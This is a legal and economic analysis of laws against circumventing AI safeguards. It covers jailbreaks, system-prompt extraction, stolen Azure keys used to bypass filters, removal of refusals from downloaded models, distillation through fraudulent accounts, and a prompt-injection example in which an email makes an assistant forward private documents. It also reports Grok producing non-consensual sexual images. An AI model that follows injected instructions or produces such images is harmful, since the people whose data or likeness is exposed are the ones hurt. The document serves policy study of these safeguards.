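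Stein's robots.txt ruling a year later depended on the same definition. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the relevant passage. The ruling only partly supports the Register's reading, because a filter stops many prompts, unlike a robots.txt file, which blocks nothing.

The ruling on SearchGuard, Google's test for keeping out scrapers, is better for AI developers. They could argue that a filter likewise puts every prompt through a process before the model answers. However, visitors have to pass SearchGuard's test, while a chatbot user only types a request.

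### What the decision leaves open

The Register's opinion doesn't bind courts, and she based it on the evidence in one proceeding. She added that she was not approving the researchers' conduct by finding that it fell outside section 1201.

She also limited her analysis to models that run on a company's servers, since the researchers gave no example of section 1201 hindering work on a downloaded model. She did not decide which copyrighted work, if any, a jailbreak gives access to. It isn't settled whether copyright protects a model, and someone who uses one through a website may never gain access to the model itself.

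The bodies that license CSS and AACS, the encryption on film discs, opposed the exemption because they feared it could cover disc players. But they also argued that getting past a chatbot's guardrails gives a user no additional access to the underlying copyrighted work. If that is right, jailbreaking a chatbot does not violate section 1201.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises on these exemptions, disagreed with the Register on one kind of jailbreak. It accepted that opening new accounts and avoiding rate limits fall outside the section, but thought that using a jailbreak to obtain a model's system prompt would be circumvention if the developer had trained the model not to reveal it. The argument for circumvention is stronger here than for an ordinary jailbreak because a system prompt is an existing text that someone wrote, while an answer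 to a forbidden question doesn't exist until the model produces it.

OpenEvidence, whose AI system answers doctors' medical questions, made a similar argument when it sued a rival, Pathway Medical, in February 2025. It alleged that a Pathway founder had registered with someone else's professional identification number and then used prompts to extract the system prompt. Its claims included violations of section 1201, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and trade-secret law.

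NTIA also accepted researchers' statements that section 1201 discouraged them, but the Register found those statements too vague. In one counterexample from the evidence, the image-generation company Midjourney banned a researcher twice, but he opened two more accounts and finished his project. The Register saw no sign that Midjourney had threatened him under section 1201. She thought that account suspensions obstructed researchers regardless of copyright law, and the researchers partly agreed in their own filings.

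An exemption for researchers might even have done harm, because in the Register's view it would have implied that everyone else who used the same methods was breaking the law. If section 1201 had applied to the researchers' work, she would have considered the work fair use, but she would still have hesitated to authorise people to use other companies' servers without permission. Running a large model is expensive, and the cost of uninvited tests could affect what the company offers to the public.

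The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which published an analysis by people who had supported the exemption, calls the decision good news for testers but warns that it isn't a safe harbour. Other methods of testing may still violate section 1201 or computer-misuse law. Researchers will have another chance to seek an exemption. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) reported in April that the next review was approaching.

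### Microsoft and the stolen keys

Two months after the Copyright Office's decision, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139. The group had used stolen keys to generate images on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which gives business customers access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes creators who built the tools, providers who sold access, and users who made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

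The first complaint, filed in December 2024 in the Eastern District of Virginia, named nobody. A version dated 27 February 2025, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), names four people, who Microsoft says are in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It makes two very different arguments about what they did wrong.

Microsoft's stronger claim is about the keys. An Azure key is a long random string that identifies a paying customer. Microsoft alleges that the group systematically stole keys from several customers and used them to enter computers open only to people who can identify themselves. If Microsoft can prove this, it has a conventional claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, much as if the group had broken into an email server. Three of the users it sued got in this way but don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so the claim against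 them doesn't depend on the filters.

Microsoft also argues that the group violated section 1201, but the stolen keys give this claim weaker support. A system that requires a key is an access control, but under the trial-court decisions that the Register followed, using someone else's valid key isn't circumvention. Microsoft responds that the group also manipulated its requests to imitate genuine ones, so it did more than enter another person's password.

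Microsoft makes a new argument about the filters. It says that its filtering software is a creative work, shaped by "nuanced artistic and safety considerations" and protected by copyright. It alleges that the group bypassed the filters by technical means and so gained access to parts of the Azure software that would otherwise have been off limits. If a court accepted this argument, many jailbreaks of hosted models could violate federal law, because most developers could describe their filters in the same way.

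This theory conflicts with the Register's view that filters don't control access. It also requires a copyrighted work that the group reached by getting past the filters. Microsoft's filtering software runs on every prompt, whether or not it blocks the request. A user who gets past it receives an image that the model would not otherwise have produced, and Microsoft doesn't claim copyright in that image.

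Microsoft's position is better than a typical chatbot developer's because, according to the complaint, it lets some trusted customers apply for full control over the filters. An unfiltered version of this service therefore exists, and people need Microsoft's authority to use it, which is closer to the case of the locked film disc. But the complaint identifies the system that manages the keys as the access control, and doesn't make the same claim for the approval process.

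Microsoft brought a separate claim under the tool ban against the people it accuses of making or supplying the tools. It asked for statutory damages for at least 2,500 violations of each of the two bans, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million per ban.

### How the case stands

The court acted quickly on Microsoft's request to shut down the operation. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) reports that by 10 January 2025 a judge had authorised Microsoft to seize a website that the company considered essential to the scheme. Microsoft says that members of the group then blamed one another and speculated about who would face consequences, and that some published personal information about its lawyers. The company takes this as evidence of deterrence. These reactions show that the lawsuit alarmed people in the group, but not how many of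 them stopped.

The court does not appear to have ruled on the filter theory. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a history of its legal campaigns up to June 2026, mentions the order to seize the group's domains but no final judgment or conviction. The page reports prison sentences in a different case, so it would probably mention any in this one.

Even a final judgment might not test the theory, because defendants abroad may never appear in court. Anna's Archive, a website of pirated books and music, ignored a lawsuit by Spotify and several music companies. Bloomberg Law's *Spotify, Publishers Win $322 Million From Illicit Liberian Site* (2026) says that about $300 million of the award was for circumventing Spotify's technical measures, and that the companies will probably never receive the money. An unopposed judgment for Microsoft would likewise be weak evidence of how a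 court would rule if a defendant contested the claim.

Microsoft cancelled and replaced the stolen keys before it sued in December 2024. According to its complaint, the abuse would otherwise have continued after that September. Cancelling the keys stopped people from using them wherever they lived.

The complaint also shows that Microsoft left a weak point in place, the keys that are the default way to sign in to most Azure services. Customers sometimes expose these keys by accident in published code. Microsoft recommends a different sign-in system for finished products but lets customers choose. A thief who uses a stolen key spends the customer's money, which gives Microsoft less reason to require the safer system, though it may keep keys just for their convenience. Nothing in the complaint suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act affected Microsoft's decision to keep keys as the default.

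### Can a prompt be unauthorised access?

The users in Microsoft's case gained access with stolen API keys. Most people who jailbreak a chatbot use their own accounts, so a plaintiff suing them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would have to show that they exceeded their authorized access.

The Supreme Court interpreted that phrase narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the law concerns which parts of a computer a person may enter, not why they enter. It described the test as whether the gates are up or down.

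A chatbot user with a valid account is allowed to access the model. A developer could argue that forbidden answers are a separate area of the system that the user isn't allowed to enter, but those answers aren't stored anywhere. The model generates them in response to a request. The argument works better for a system prompt or another customer's conversations, which are stored information that the user has no right to see.

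In *Van Buren*, the Court did not decide whether only technical barriers can restrict access or whether contracts can too. If contracts can, a developer could try to turn its terms of service into limits on access. But the Court was worried about making criminals of the millions of people who break a website's rules, for example by exaggerating on a dating profile. Courts that share this worry are unlikely to treat an ordinary jailbreak as a federal crime.

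A user who comes back after a ban takes a greater risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a company had accessed Facebook's computers without authorization when it kept using them after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP address. So a researcher who opens a new account after a suspension might be safe under section 1201, as the Register suggests, but still face a computer-misuse claim. To bring that claim, a private company usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which one jailbreak would rarely cause.

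The legal position changes when an AI system can act for someone else. Suppose an assistant can read its owner's email, and a stranger sends it a message that makes it forward private documents. The stranger has obtained stored information from another person's account without permission to read it, which is much closer to ordinary computer intrusion than persuading a chatbot to write something offensive in one's own account.

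British law gives prosecutors more scope to bring a case. Under the Computer Misuse Act, access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question". A developer could argue that it consented to ordinary conversations but not to jailbreaks, though the user runs the same program either way. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish serious cases of intentional, unauthorised access to a computer system if the intruder gets past a security measure. It is unclear whether a trained refusal is a security measure or only a limit on what the system produces. China's criminal code, which punishes intrusion and the supply of tools designed for it, raises much the same question.

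### Breaking the developer's rules

A jailbreak is most clearly a breach of contract. Under the customer agreement that Microsoft quotes in its complaint, customers must not "work around any technical limitations" in a product. OpenAI's terms for ordinary users also forbid bypassing its safeguards. These clauses cover bypassing a safeguard with prompts as well as with stolen keys, however weak the safeguard is.

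A developer rarely needs a court to enforce its terms of use. Microsoft says its software looks for harmful prompts and suspicious patterns of use, and authorised employees can review what it flags. Microsoft normally warns the customer and gives them a chance to explain, and can then suspend or close the account. A lawsuit would usually cost far more than the developer could recover from one user, since the developer would have to prove how much money it lost because of the jailbreak.

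Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, which matters most for bypass services. The people who stole Azure keys had not necessarily agreed to a contract with Microsoft, so Microsoft accuses them of interfering with its contracts with the customers they stole from. Someone who publishes a jailbreak without opening an account may not be bound by the developer's terms.

A user can still commit a crime with an answer. In 2024 a Tokyo court convicted a man who had used chatbots to help him write ransomware. His crime was creating a computer virus, so prosecutors did not need a law against jailbreaks.

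### Removing refusals from a downloaded model

A user who removes the refusals from a downloaded model is changing a copy they already have. Computer-misuse law protects other people's computers, so it doesn't help the developer if the user works on their own machine.

Section 1201 probably doesn't help either, though the Register made no finding about downloaded models. Research in the record showed that fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples, can weaken its refusals even when the person doing it doesn't intend to. Partly for that reason, the Register doubted that trained refusals could count as an effective control, and the same doubt applies to a downloaded copy. The argument that removing refusals is circumvention is weaker for a downloaded copy, because the user already has the whole model and gains access to nothing new.

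A developer can still forbid the removal of refusals by contract, through the model's licence, but it has no practical way to see what people do with their copies. Meta's policy for its Llama 3.2 models forbids users to remove safety measures. Other developers, including DeepSeek and OpenAI, have released models under standard open-source licences that allow almost any change.

European law puts some duties on people who modify AI models, but those duties seldom apply to someone who removes a model's refusals. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

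### Newer offences

Some recent laws and bills punish particular harmful uses of AI without mentioning jailbreaks. The Take It Down Act, which became law in the United States in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. It would cover someone who published the kind of image that Storm-2139's customers made, no matter how they got past the filters.

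Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, includes an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI image generator designed to produce sexual images of children. This resembles a tool ban, and someone who removed a model's refusals for that purpose could commit the offence. But the offence depends on what the generator is for, so it applies equally to a model that never had any refusals. The law therefore helps a developer equally whether its safeguards are strong, weak or absent.

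China has adopted rules much closer to the DMCA for one kind of AI safeguard, the labels on AI-generated material. The rules, in force since September 2025, require these labels and forbid people to maliciously remove, alter or hide them, or to supply tools or services for doing so. An American bill, the COPIED Act, would ban some removal of information about where digital content came from. Both measures concern labels on finished output, which identify it as AI-made but don't stop anyone from making it.

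Microsoft wants broader changes. In a paper cited in its account of the Storm-2139 case, it urged American lawmakers to modernise criminal law so that the police can deal with people who abuse AI. Its lawsuit shows why a company might want a clearer law, because Microsoft had to present its filters as creative works to bring them under a statute written for films and music.

### Copying a model through its answers

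Developers have complained more loudly about rivals distilling their models, which harms their business. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do it with their own models, to make a small model that behaves like a large and expensive one. A rival can do the same by collecting millions of answers through ordinary accounts, which saves it much of the cost of developing a model.

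In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a House of Representatives committee that month. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and decides which accounts to count as fraudulent, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much those companies' models improved.

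Existing law gives developers little help in stopping rivals from using an AI system's answers to build a competing model. Copyright doesn't protect text that a machine writes without a human author, so the answers are probably free to copy. Spreading requests over thousands of accounts avoids rate limits and regional restrictions, but under the Register's reasoning, section 1201 doesn't cover evading rate limits or registering falsely. Continuing to use the system after a ban could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as it did in *Power Ventures*. The practice most clearly violates the terms of service, which commonly forbid it, but an American company would struggle to enforce them against a rival in China.

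The developers have therefore sought help from the government. A bill in the House would impose sanctions on foreign companies that extract American models' capabilities in this way. Sanctions don't depend on whether a rate limit is an access control, and they can affect a foreign company that needs American chips or customers. The expected penalty for such a company could be far larger than any award of damages.

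Meanwhile, the developers have strengthened their defences. They look for groups of accounts that behave alike and for prompts that seem designed to collect training data, and they close accounts they link to extraction. They have also begun to share information about suspected campaigns, so that a company banned by one developer can't move to another unnoticed. This helps them even though they compete, because the same companies may be copying all of them.

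The developers are asking for tougher laws while improving their technology, as the phone companies did when faced with cloned phones. They began their detection work before the House passed any sanctions, so a new penalty can't explain that work. The work also doesn't show what they would do once a penalty was in place. If sanctions worked, developers might spend less on detection because fewer rivals would try to copy their models. But to impose sanctions, the government would need evidence of who was responsible, and much of it would have to come from the developers' own monitoring.

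## What makes AI developers strengthen safeguards, and would a ban on circumvention change that?

When someone uses an AI system to defraud or stalk a stranger, the stranger bears the loss first. The developer shares the loss only if a court or regulator makes it pay, or if bad publicity drives customers away. Much like the phone companies that left calls open to eavesdroppers, AI developers therefore have little reason to strengthen their safeguards unless something raises their share of the loss. A ban on circumvention could lower that share, because a developer facing a lawsuit could blame a user who had broken the law.

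### Who pays when an AI safeguard fails

In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe over an ex-boyfriend who had stalked her. Her complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system closed the man's account in August 2025 and that an employee restored it the next day. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. If the allegations are true, the safety system worked and the employee overrode it. The man hadn't circumvented anything, so a ban on circumvention wouldn't have protected her.

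OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits over a February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people. It had closed the killer's first account eight months before the shooting without telling the police. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026) reports that in November the company asked a federal court in California to dismiss the cases. It argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects chatbot conversations, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product. The last argument matters because, under American law, the maker of a defective product can be liable without proof of carelessness.

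OpenAI made a similar argument in Florida about a university shooting. According to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026), the company told the court that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. If courts accept these arguments, developers will bear very little of such losses, whether or not circumvention is illegal.

Other lawsuits increase the developer's share. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints filed by state attorneys general on 14 October.

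The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication and that she died as a result. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that they rely on OpenAI's published rulebook for its models. Users can't override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on medical advice has lower authority. This difference resembles the phone companies' quick response to cloned phones and slow response to eavesdropping, since copyright owners can make a developer pay. But it is weaker evidence, because the same rulebook sets firm limits on help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and a firm rule against all advice about medicines would also block useful answers.

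### The circumvention defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations about suicide.

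OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Raine's own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm, as Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. Storyboard18, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its protections, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Raine had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

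The parents' case depends on foreseeability. Ruggeri (2025), in *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens*, summarises their claim that OpenAI failed to address foreseeable risks. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse excuses a product's maker only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's terms of use help show that the use was unauthorised, but they undermine the claim that it was unforeseeable, because a company forbids bypassing its safeguards only if it expects some users to try. Developers also train their models to resist jailbreaks and pay people to find new ones. The misuse defence may still reduce the damages, since a jury can take the user's own fault into account.

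The California courts have been slow to reach these questions. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy issued an order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) that joined the Raines' lawsuit with others against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts twelve cases and reports that Murphy paused them until a trial judge was assigned. His order decided how the courts would handle the cases but did not rule on the circumvention defence. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that in December the families were still trying to establish OpenAI's responsibility.

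Two cases suggest that such claims can survive the early stages. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that in 2025 a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company. The parties settled before the court reached the merits. In California, a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* says the judge upheld the verdict in June 2026 because the platform's design had caused harm regardless of the content on it. Meta expects to win on appeal.

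### What a ban would add to the defence

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account usually breaks only a contract. If jailbreaking were a crime, the developer would have a stronger defence in an American court, especially against a claim by the user.

California courts presume that someone who broke a safety law was negligent if the law was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. Breaking a website's terms creates no such presumption. Some states also refuse to hear claims that arise from the claimant's own serious crime. New York's highest court applied this rule in *Barker v. Kallash* (1984) to a 15-year-old who injured himself while building a pipe bomb and then sued over the supply of the powder. Courts might consider a jailbreak too minor for the rule, but that would be harder to argue if jailbreaking were punishable by prison.

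Blaming the user for misusing a chatbot is a weaker defence when the victim is someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly encouraged his delusions about her. Both estates sued OpenAI. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Seeborg allowed the two lawsuits to continue separately. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others was a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. Neither lawsuit is about a jailbreak, but a developer that could blame the son for misusing its chatbot couldn't blame his mother for that.

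A ban could still reduce what the developer pays to third parties. In California, defendants who share the blame for an injury generally each pay only their own percentage of the damages for pain and grief. Suppose a jury awards a family $10 million for grief and assigns 60% of the blame to the developer and 40% to the person who jailbroke its model. The developer pays $6 million. If jailbreaking is a crime, and the jury therefore assigns the developer only 30% of the blame, the developer pays $3 million. The family must then try to collect the other $7 million from the jailbreaker, who may be in prison.

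Courts don't have to reason this way. Judge Selna let the cities' claims against Kia and Hyundai proceed even though car theft is a crime, because the companies could have foreseen the thefts. A developer whose safeguards failed in a familiar way might also be unable to get such claims dismissed. But even a modest change in a developer's odds at trial would matter, because most lawsuits settle and the amount depends on what each side expects from a trial.

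In the invented model, a developer that bears 30% of the loss builds robustness of 0.41, and 67% of people circumvent. Suppose a ban cuts the developer's share to 20% and carries an expected penalty of only 0.1, because jailbreakers are hard to trace. The developer then builds no robustness, and 90% of people circumvent. If the ban instead leaves the share at 30%, robustness falls to 0.31 and circumvention stays at 67%. A ban that cuts the share to 20% does good only if its expected penalty exceeds about 0.41.

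### Laws that allow or bar the defence

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law lets them argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so OpenAI can still blame users who get past its safeguards.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive comes much closer to barring the circumvention defence. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defect and a third party's actions together cause an injury, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw. A European injured by another person's jailbreak could therefore claim full compensation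 from the developer if the weak safeguard counted as a defect. The developer can still seek a reduction if the injured person was at fault. The directive covers injury, including recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data, but not money lost to fraud.

Some American bills would expand AI developers' liability, and others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, so OpenAI could no longer argue that ChatGPT is only a service. A 2026 Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported, would shield the largest developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer could meet the reporting condition by publishing a report that accurately described a weak safeguard.

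### What European law requires of developers

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks and, where appropriate, include measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make the model err. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into products that other safety laws already cover.

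Article 15 requires robustness, but it doesn't cover most jailbreaks, because it applies to high-risk systems and a general chatbot usually isn't one. It is also unclear whether a customer who signs in with a valid account counts as an unauthorised third party.

Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever their use. Developers must test these models against attack, reduce "systemic" risks and protect the models from theft. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is one way for developers to show that they comply. Its safety chapter calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and lists jailbreaking and further training of the model as examples of that pressure. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

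The code defines robustness by the result, so a developer can't satisfy it merely by having a filter. But the duty is strictest for four risks: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that helps one person defraud another may fall outside all four.

A new ban on AI-made intimate images fills part of this gap from 2 December 2026. It forbids companies to offer AI systems that are designed to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, or that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent people from making such images. A developer with reasonable measures isn't in breach just because one user gets past them. The developer's legal position therefore depends on the strength of its safeguard, as it does under a protection threshold,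 but a developer that falls short faces a fine instead of only losing legal protection. Courts and regulators still have to decide what is reasonable.

### Proposals in Washington

The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require the largest developers to test their models and have registered outside evaluators review them. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The government could ask a judge to block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and result from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

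Like the European code, the draft concentrates on catastrophes, so it would put little direct pressure on developers to strengthen safeguards against stalking, fraud or sexual images. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic would be subject to the bill and has an interest in a single set of national rules that it helped to write.

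The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the summer of 2026, would require developers to keep the technical ability to restrict or shut down powerful systems. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* reports fines of up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million for disobeying an emergency order. The bill would help developers respond after a safeguard failed, but it would not require them to make the safeguard hard to circumvent.

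### Grok and the threat to punish users

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers requests on the social network X. In the last days of 2025, many users began asking it to alter photographs of women and girls so that they appeared undressed or nearly undressed, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

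Musk first responded by threatening users, writing on 3 January 2026 that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Grok continued to produce the images.

On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it said it had stopped the account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British regulator, had opened an investigation.

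These changes didn't solve the problem. In the following weeks, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second.

In the model's terms, Musk's threat was meant to raise the expected penalty, and the later changes raised robustness. The threat probably raised the penalty very little, because the users were numerous and often anonymous, and many of the images of adults were legal in some places. The effects of the threat and the changes are hard to compare because publicity and official pressure grew during the same two weeks. That pressure also seems to be the most likely reason the company changed the system.

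Most of these users did not circumvent anything, because Grok did what they asked. A ban on circumvention would not have applied to them or given xAI a reason to add the missing safeguard. The new European ban on offering such systems without reasonable safety measures addresses this failure.

### How hard are AI safeguards to get past?

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published some of the best measurements of how well safeguards resist attack. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, in the later one.

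The institute nevertheless found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. It also found that the strength of safeguards varied widely between developers and between kinds of misuse, with the strongest ones guarding against biological weapons misuse. In April 2026 it reported that its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

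These times come from skilled specialists with good access, so they don't show how long an ordinary user would need. They also measure only the first success. If someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The 40-fold increase comes from comparing two models, so it isn't an estimate of how fast the whole industry is improving.

Robust safeguards also require less computing power than they did. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that a set of filters reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts in its own tests from 86% to 4.4%, but used about 24% more computing power. A year later it reported a version that added only about 1%. In the model, halving the cost of a unit of robustness from 20 to 10 leads a developer that bears 30% of the loss to build 1.10 units instead of 0.41, which cuts circumvention from 67% to 33%. Research that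 makes safeguards cheaper can therefore reduce circumvention as much as a fairly ambitious law.

Developers mostly say they spend more on safeguards because their models have become more dangerous. Anthropic introduced stronger protection with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Its published policy required the stronger protection once it could not rule this out. OpenAI gave a similar explanation two months later for the safeguards on ChatGPT's agent. These accounts come from the companies and flatter them, but the timing fits their explanation. Neither company credited a ban on circumvention.

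Lawsuits and publicity seem to matter more for everyday harms. Thubron writes that OpenAI made several changes because of the Raines' lawsuit, including stopping ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. OpenAI relaxed some related restrictions a month later.

Developers protect strongly against biological misuse, even though strangers would suffer nearly all of the harm from an attack. This is a problem for the idea that developers protect only themselves. Perhaps a developer linked to a mass killing would expect to lose its business, making its share of the loss far larger than in a case of fraud. The people who run these companies may also care about the victims, a motive the model leaves out. In either case, rare catastrophes get more attention than common harms such as harassment, where each incident hurts the developer little.

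### Five possible rules

A legislature could outlaw jailbreaking in several ways, with very different effects on robustness. The table applies the invented model to a developer that bears 30% of the loss, when each unit of robustness costs 20. The expected penalty for a jailbreak is 0.1 wherever jailbreaking itself is banned.

| Rule | Further assumption | Robustness | Share who circumvent |
|---|---|---|---|
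| No new law | None | 0.41 | 67% |
| Act ban | The ban cuts the developer's share of the loss to 20% | 0 | 90% |
| Tool ban | Each unit of robustness takes a fifth more effort to get past | 0.49 | 56% |
| Protection only for safeguards that pass an outside test | The test requires 0.7 | 0.70 | 45% |
| Act ban with a robustness duty | The duty requires 1.2 and the developer complies | 1.20 | 27% |
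| Act ban with a research safe harbour and no liability shield | Publicity from testing raises the developer's share to 40% | 0.59 | 50% |

**An act ban** is the only rule in the table that makes matters worse, and it does so because of the assumed change in liability. Without that change, it would do almost nothing. The phone companies' history supports this milder prediction, since a ban on eavesdropping didn't lead them to encrypt calls. The harsher prediction rests on legal reasoning, because nobody has yet observed a developer using an act ban to escape liability for a jailbreak.

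Banning the sale of circumvention tools kept large companies from selling DVD copiers and pushed manufacturers to accept licences that required tamper-resistant players. A similar ban for AI would target people who sell ready-made bypass services, as Microsoft did when it sued Storm-2139. These sellers need customers and often a website, so some can be found and shut down through the courts. But many jailbreaks are short pieces of text that people can share for free, so the table assumes a much smaller effect than the doubling in the earlier example. A broad ban on publishing jailbreaks would also restrict researchers, and in the United States it would face a First Amendment challenge.

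**Protection that depends on an outside test.** The robots.txt rulings suggest that owners who want legal protection have to replace a safeguard that blocks nothing. A test before release, like the EPA's inspection of engine settings, would also spare judges from assessing a safeguard after someone has bypassed it. The rule's weakness is its small reward. With an expected penalty of 0.1, the developer ignores any test that requires robustness of about 0.8 or more, because the protection isn't worth the expense.

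A larger reward would persuade the developer to do more. If passing the test also cuts the developer's share of the loss to 20%, it will build robustness up to about 1.1, and circumvention falls to 30%. If every developer got the same reduction in liability automatically, they would build no robustness. Victims recover a smaller share of their losses under the test, but there are far fewer losses, so the amount that falls on people other than the developer drops from 47 to 24. Under the plain act ban, it rises to 72. The Illinois bill would give developers a liability shield in return for publishing reports, so it would produce this benefit only if its conditions included a demanding test.

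If a ban is combined with a robustness duty, nearly all of the effect comes from the duty. Carmakers fitted immobilisers to all new cars sold in the Netherlands when the EU required them. Kia and Hyundai fitted them in Canada, which also required them, but mostly not in the United States, although car theft was illegal in all three countries. The ban helps against people who get past even a strong safeguard, as it does against truck owners who remove their pollution controls. In the model, the developer complies only if the expected fine for ignoring the duty exceeds about 6. That threshold rises to about 11 if the ban also cuts the developer's share of liability to 20%, so a legislature that adopts both should state that the ban doesn't reduce the developer's liability.

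**A ban with a research safe harbour and no liability shield.** In the table, the larger benefit of protecting testers comes from publicity, which makes weak safeguards more expensive for the developer. Sun's quick repairs to Java after outsiders defeated its security support this, but no study has measured how much publicity raises a developer's spending. If publicity doesn't change spending, and the safeguard has the kind of hidden flaw described earlier, free testing reduces circumvention only from 74% to 71%. Participants in the European code already promise not to retaliate against the outside evaluators they admit, provided the evaluators follow certain conditions, but protecting researchers whom a developer would rather keep out would require a statute.

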